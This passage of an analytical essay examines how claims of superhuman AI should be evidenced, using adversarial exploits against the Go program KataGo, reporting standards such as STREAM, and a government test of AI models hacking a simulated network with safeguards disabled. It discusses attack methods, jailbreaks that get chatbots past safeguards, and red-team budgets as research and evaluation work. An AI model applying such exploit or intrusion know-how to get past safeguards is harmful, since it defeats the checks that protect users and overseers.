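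| Search | Chance of many weaknesses if it finds an exploit | If it finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 67% | 5% |
| Huge | 24% | 1% |

The chance was 20% before either search. A success after a huge search barely changes it, because such a search would probably have succeeded anyway. An exploit found with little computation is therefore much more worrying than one that took a lot, even ignoring how many people have the resources to look for it. The ring attack is somewhere in the middle, since its training took 14% as much computation as KataGo's. If it had taken more than KataGo's, the attacker might simply have been a better player.

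An exploit should also count for more if people can carry it out themselves. Far more opponents can then use it, including in places that ban computer help. The weakness must also cover many positions, since a person can't memorise an exact reply to everything the program might do. Older weaknesses in Go programs were narrower. Some programs misplayed a complicated corner sequence called the Flying Dagger, and others misread ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board. Opponents could also sometimes replay the important moves of a game that a program had already lost. One of the attack's developers says targeted countermeasures dealt with the Flying Dagger and ladders, so people can't use them to win consistently against top programs.

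If an exploit also works against other programs, that suggests the cause is something they share, such as self-play, rather than an accident of one training run. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could develop an exploit on a program that anyone can download, then use it against one whose owner keeps it private.

Repairs help to distinguish a narrow fault from a broad one. One added rule stopped the passing trick and barely weakened the program, which won 461 of 1,000 games against the unpatched version when both searched 2,048 positions. That exploit should hardly lower anyone's opinion of how well KataGo plays Go. The ring weakness, however, returned in new forms after each repair. One comment on the forum post describes how such a cycle could go on forever. The program learns to defend against rings in one corner, the attacker moves to another, and the program forgets the first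 corner while it learns about the second. In the nine-round experiment, KataGo kept beating the older attackers, so it hadn't forgotten, but newly trained attackers still found rings that it misjudged.

The most serious exploits show that a system lacks a concept everyone assumed it had. The post's author had been certain that strong Go programs understood liberties. If Wu is right that KataGo counts some of a ring's liberties more than once, its method still gives the right answer in almost every position, so good results in ordinary games don't show that the method is correct. Once someone knows which concept is missing, they can predict failures in positions nobody has tried.

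The ring attack should therefore greatly lower confidence in how KataGo handles unusual groups, and moderately lower confidence in other programs trained through self-play. It should barely change expectations about KataGo's results against people who don't know the attack.

### What a failed search shows

After KataGo's retraining, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the May 2023 network, which used 32 visits a move. If an attacker wins none of n games, the upper end of the 95% interval for its win rate is

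1 − 0.025^(1/n),

which is about 7.1% for 50 games. Wang and colleagues also ran 2,050 games in which the network used only 11 visits, and the attacker won 119, or 5.8%. If its true win rate at 32 visits had still been 5.8%, it would have lost all 50 games about 5% of the time. So even for this one attacker, 50 losses don't show that the attack had stopped working.

Games against the old attacker don't measure how the system would do against other attackers. After a further 1,155 GPU-days of training, the same attacker was back to a 47% win rate at 4,096 visits, and it won 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits. Playing more games against it before that training would have lowered the 7.1% limit on its win rate, but would not have made these later wins any less likely.

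To learn about future attackers, researchers have to train more attackers. The same formula applies, with n as the number of independent training runs instead of games. If one run fails, the chance that another run of the same kind succeeds could still be as high as 97.5%. That upper limit falls to 52% after five failures and 17% after 20. These limits apply only to runs with the same method and budget, and the gift attack was found by a run with a different starting point.

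Years of public use apparently never exposed the ring weakness, but they are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem. If large rings arise in 0.1% of games, a player would need about 3,000 games for a 95% chance of seeing one. Against opponents who win 1% of the time, KataGo would also lose about 30 of those games for ordinary reasons. A player who saw it ignore a threatened ring might well assume it had read further ahead. KataGo's users played far more than 3,000 games between them, but hardly any of them were trying to make it fail.

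### Reliance and danger

An exploit matters in different ways to someone who wants to rely on a system and to someone who fears what it could do. Suppose a club is considering betting its savings that KataGo will beat any challenger. It needs to know how KataGo does against its hardest opponent, and the ring attack is a good reason not to make the bet. Now suppose a player will lose his savings unless he beats KataGo tomorrow. A winning strategy helps him only if he knows it, can carry it out, and faces a version of KataGo that it still works against.

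The second player is in the same position as someone who has to stop a system from doing harm. The researchers who attacked KataGo had a frozen copy, could query it as often as they liked, and could lose hundreds of thousands of games while they learned. Someone facing a harmful system may have no copy and only one chance. Its operators may also retrain it after the first defeat, as KataGo's developers did, and that person would then have to find another exploit.

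A harmful system may not need to be reliable either. Claude's attack on the signature scheme HAWK had to work only once, and HAWK would be no safer if Claude could be tricked into losing at Go. To judge how much harm a system could do, people therefore need to know the best it can achieve with good tools and several attempts. Huan Zhang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, says in the Scientific American article that the Go results might superficially suggest people will keep important cognitive advantages for some time. He thinks it matters more that researchers don't fully understand the systems they build.

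Some exploits make a system more dangerous. The article's example is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a chatbot to give out harmful information its developers trained it to withhold. A jailbreak gets past the chatbot's safeguards but leaves its knowledge intact, so whoever wrote the prompt can use that knowledge. Gleave said in 2024 that if researchers can't remove exploitable weaknesses in a game as simple as Go, there is little prospect of doing so soon for chatbots.

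## What a capability claim should report

The club that bets on KataGo and the player who has to beat it need different facts about the program, and calling it "superhuman" doesn't provide them. The testers usually know most of these facts already, such as who the human opponents were, how long they had, and how hard anyone tried to make the system fail. Several published standards recommend reporting them. These standards cover the human side of a comparison well, but cover attacks in much less detail.

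### What STREAM asks about people

STREAM is a checklist of 28 items for the reports that AI companies publish with new models. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. They wrote it for benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but most of the items would suit tests of other abilities. A report earns half a point for meeting an item's minimum and a full point for meeting all of it. Five of the items concern comparison with people:

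| Topic | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | How many people took the test, and their qualifications | How the testers recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Scores | The people's average, or another suitable statistic | Its uncertainty, and any important difference between the people's test and the model's |
| Conditions | Time allowed, and resources such as internet access | How the testers motivated people, and how long a typical question took them |
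| No human baseline | The reason | Details that support the reason, such as an estimated cost |
| Substitute for a baseline | Another way to interpret the score, such as thresholds chosen by experts | Why the substitute is valid, and its main uncertainties |

McCaslin and colleagues expect two kinds of good reason for leaving out a human baseline. The baseline may be infeasible because of cost, law or safety, or uninformative, for example because weaker models have already far outscored experts. Developers will probably give the second reason more often as models improve. Its strength depends on the quality of the earlier comparison, which may have had the faults that Wei and others found in their review of human baselines.

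All of this has to appear in the model report, even if someone else measured the baseline and published it elsewhere. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which fifteen specialists had eight hours, could use the internet but not AI, and earned $200 an hour plus bonuses for high scores. They averaged 62%, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 72%. A reader can see from the interval that a model scoring 65% has not clearly outperformed the specialists.

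STREAM grades how a test is reported, not how good the test is. The human baseline for the reading test ReCoRD, set by people paid $3.60 an hour, would count as properly reported if the testers disclosed the pay and the other details. Disclosure still helps a lot. Nori and colleagues' preprint disclosed how little time and help the doctors had, so more than a year before the published version corrected for it, careful readers could tell that the comparison favoured MAI-DxO.

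Jaffe and Sherburn also report their conditions well. They did not tell the AI programmer that ran the experiments whether its instructions came from a person or a model. They also warn that a model's compute multiplier depends on the tasks, the computing budget, the programmer and the experts' skill.

### Medical guidelines

McCaslin and colleagues cite CONSORT, a long-established guideline for reporting clinical trials, as a precedent. Medical researchers have since written versions for AI. CONSORT-AI, from 2020, covers randomized trials, where the human baseline is usually a control group that receives ordinary care. It asks researchers to identify the version of the system, the expertise its users need and how its output contributed to decisions. It also asks them to analyse the system's errors or explain why they didn't. Such an analysis would address Wei Xing's complaint that nobody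 had examined which patients the model got wrong in the emergency study.

DECIDE-AI, from 2022, covers small early studies in which clinicians use a system with real patients. It recommends that researchers describe how they recruited the clinicians and prepared them to use the system. TRIPOD-LLM, from 2025, covers language models in medicine. It recommends that researchers report how they compared the model with people and, if people graded the answers, the graders' qualifications and how closely they agreed.

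STREAM mostly treats people as a comparison for the system, while CONSORT-AI and DECIDE-AI also treat them as its users. A company that says its model diagnoses better than doctors needs to report how it compared the two. If it says that patients do better when doctors have the model, it also needs to report how the doctors used it, because in several studies doctors with an AI system scored lower than the system alone.

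### How well developers comply

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who also co-wrote STREAM, applied its checklist to company reports from spring 2025. These reports predate the checklist and were among the most detailed of the time. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 items that applied to one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19.

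Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models, so readers of its report could not tell how Gemini compared with human experts. Reed and colleagues added published human scores and found that Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and roughly level on the other three. They note that their own comparison is imperfect because the experts answered a harder version of a virology test than Gemini did.

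The version of a test can change how two models compare. In the o3 report, OpenAI used a form of the same virology test with one correct choice per question, and o3 scored 59%, no better than its predecessor o1. When the test's makers later asked both models to find every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

There doesn't seem to be a similar count for reports published in 2026. The closest evidence is in *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which built a database of about 100,000 public results for 5,816 models. It grouped the results by model, benchmark and measure, and 96.5% of the groups lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 180 model-benchmark pairs, both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

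In the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, about half of the scores also differed by more than 5%, the threshold Reuel and colleagues use. But 98.2% of the pairs had results from only one party, so readers usually have no second score for comparison.

The database covers results from all years, many of them from leaderboards, and a developer may have published a missing setting elsewhere. It also contains little information about human baselines. The database is good evidence that people generally can't repeat a published test from the public record, but weak evidence about how well 2026 reports follow STREAM.

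### Five levels of claim

The five levels proposed below rank claims of superhuman performance by the evidence behind them. They combine the published requirements with the results from games, mathematics and medicine. None of the standards above ranks claims this way. Morris and colleagues' levels rank systems by how many people they outperform.

| Level | Claim | Evidence it needs | Where the five systems stand |
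|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It did this once | An independent check, the number of attempts, and the part people played | Claude, for the Riemann hypothesis |
| 2 | It is better than named people on average | Scores for both under stated conditions, with an interval that excludes a tie | MAI-DxO, against generalists on simulated cases |
| 3 | It is better than the best people with time and tools | Leading specialists who can prepare, use their normal tools and have a reason to try | A leading chess engine and KataGo, mostly on indirect evidence |
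| 4 | It is still better under attack | Attackers who search for weaknesses with a stated budget and don't find a winning one | None; the 2022 KataGo failed |
| 5 | Nobody can beat it by more than a stated margin | A proof or calculation that covers every possible opponent | Cepheus |

Claude is at level 1 because the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a single result. The levels rank evidence, not difficulty, and the proof is harder than most tasks on which a system could reach level 2. To reach level 2 in mathematics, a model would have to attempt a fixed set of problems alongside named mathematicians who had the same amount of time.

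MAI-DxO scored 83%, while doctors with textbooks and web search scored 36%, a gap that easily rules out a tie. The result stays at level 2 because specialists and hospital teams, who handle such cases in practice, did not take part.

Level 3 needs a rule about tools. Chess players normally use engines, and a player who can copy an engine's moves during a game is as strong as that engine. The rule should therefore allow tools for preparation but exclude tools that can do the whole task from the test itself. Even with this rule, the evidence for today's engines is indirect, because it comes from ratings and odds games rather than serious even matches. I would still accept the claim, because grandmasters do badly against engines in fast games even when they start with an extra knight.

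The evidence for KataGo is similar. Shin Jin-seo had five hours a game and time to prepare, and he lost once despite a two-stone head start. Kellin Pelrine beat an earlier version without a head start, but he had learned the method from a program trained to attack it, so his wins belong under level 4.

The match between Ataraxos and Pim Niemeijer comes closest to a direct test at level 3, because Niemeijer was a champion with weeks to prepare, a fixed opponent and money at stake. Such a match can be fairly short if the lead is large. If no games are drawn, the shortest match that can rule out equal strength at the 95% level is six straight wins.

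A system doesn't have to pass the levels in order. Cepheus reached level 5 without anyone training an attacker, since the calculation that bounds its losses covers every possible attacker. But a bound on losses doesn't show that a system beats anyone. No opponent can beat a player who picks rock, paper or scissors at random on average, but that player only breaks even. A superhuman claim at level 5 therefore also needs results against people. Cepheus won comfortably against visitors to a website, but no one has tested whether it would beat the best specialists by a meaningful amount.

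### Reporting an attack

A level 4 claim means little unless readers know how hard the attackers tried. The attacks on KataGo suggest five things to disclose:

| Disclosure | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Access to the system | The attackers could query KataGo's network on any position. Attackers who could only play games might have found less. |
| Compute, including earlier attackers | The attacker that beat the May 2024 network had 293 GPU-days of new training, but 3,671 in total. |
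| Number of attempts | After five failed training runs, the chance that another succeeds could still be as high as 52%. |
| Whether the attacker adapted | An attacker trained on the previous network won 3% of games against the May 2024 one. An adapted attacker won 75%. |
| Results at several strengths | The passing trick stopped working at 32 visits. The original ring attack still won 72% of games at ten million. |

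Published standards support part of this list. STREAM's checklist covers how much effort testers put into getting past a model's safeguards, such as training to refuse harmful requests, and gives the example of a team that spent 240 hours over six weeks. It also covers the number of runs, any limits on computing, and results under other conditions. *Audit Cards* (2025), by Staufer and others, is a template for describing the circumstances of an audit, including the computing power and data available to the auditors. STREAM's checklist doesn't cover whether an attacker adapted to the latest version or inherited its training. Those two requirements come from the Go experiments, where leaving them out would have made the repairs look much better than they were.

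Testers should also say in advance what result would change their conclusion. STREAM asks for this, but Reed and colleagues found that none of the three reports did so specifically. Otherwise, a developer whose system loses can decide afterwards that the attack was unfair. KataGo's defenders could have argued this about the passing trick, with some reason, but the argument would have been harder to make if everyone had agreed beforehand on the scoring rules and the amount of search.

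### Conditions in a cyber test

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave a good example of stating the conditions of a test. It had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing whether AI models can break in without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network had stronger security than an earlier one and that AISI had not deliberately left a way in.

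GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which suggests a true success rate of at least 74% under these conditions. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and a twelfth stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Unfinished runs should be reported because testers who leave out runs without saying so can make a mixed record look perfect.

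Several conditions limit what these results show:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, a fact it also states in the abstract of its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).
- No security team was watching the network. In an earlier comparison of open-weight and frontier models, AISI had already said that its simulated networks lack active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts.
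- A setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).
- AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from before its release.

The first condition is the right one for judging how dangerous a model could be if someone got past its safeguards, but it can't show how often the public version would help an attacker. The lack of defenders is a bigger gap, since a real company might notice an intruder during an attack that takes many hours. Only runs without the setup error could show how much the error helped. Thesis9 rightly concludes that the test doesn't show that anyone could use the public version to break into a real company.

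It also matters whether a claim reports a typical result or the best one. The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the time of the fastest run. The article also gives the median, 15.4 hours and $168, which is a better guide to what the model usually does. STREAM recommends reporting both a typical and a best result for dangerous abilities, because a single success can do harm.

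None of this makes the models superhuman hackers at level 2. AISI estimated that people would need 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack on the earlier network. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The estimate helps readers understand the size of the task, but a level 2 claim needs times from people who tried it.

### Objections to a stricter standard

The reporting itself is unlikely to be too expensive for developers. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers and found that many items take only a few sentences. Testing people costs more, but the hypothetical baseline of 15 specialists would cost $24,000 before bonuses, which is little for a company that trains frontier models.

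Attacks can be far more expensive. If an hour on a V100 graphics card costs a dollar, the passing attacker cost about $490 to train and the ring attacker about $53,000. The ring attacker used 14% as much computation as KataGo's training, and spending that share on attacking a frontier language model would be enormously expensive. But level 4 only requires testers to state their budget, not to match the one used against KataGo. A developer who can't afford a serious attack can make a level 2 claim instead.

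Publishing exploits can help attackers, as it did when people learned to beat KataGo from published games. The harm is small for a Go program, and publication also helped the developers collect ring positions for retraining. For a jailbreak that gets weapons advice out of a chatbot, the harm could outweigh the benefit. STREAM lets developers leave out hazardous details if they give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then confirms the relevant facts in the report. Developers could do the same with exploits by publishing the success rate, budget and level of access but keeping the method private.

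Secrecy makes a result harder to check. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry, lists replication by other evaluators, where feasible, among the purposes of disclosure. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests on its diesel cars as a warning about relying on companies' own evidence. An outside body that read only the company's summary would not have caught the manipulation, so outside evaluators should be able to run the exploit themselves.

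Contrary to the last objection, a system can qualify if the standard limits how much computation attackers may use. Without a limit, an attacker could use as much computation as the program's training did and always at least match it by training a copy. Only a program that played perfectly could be sure of withstanding an attacker with even more. After nine rounds of retraining, KataGo at 4,096 visits won about 95% of its games against two new attackers trained with 5% and 9% as much computation as KataGo. It still lost most games to the ninth attacker, which had used 26%, so its developers could claim level 4 only for attackers like the two new ones.

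A developer could also game level 4 by naming a tiny budget or a weak attacker. The claim would then be true but nearly worthless, so the developer should state the budget and the attacker's results in the same sentence as the claim.
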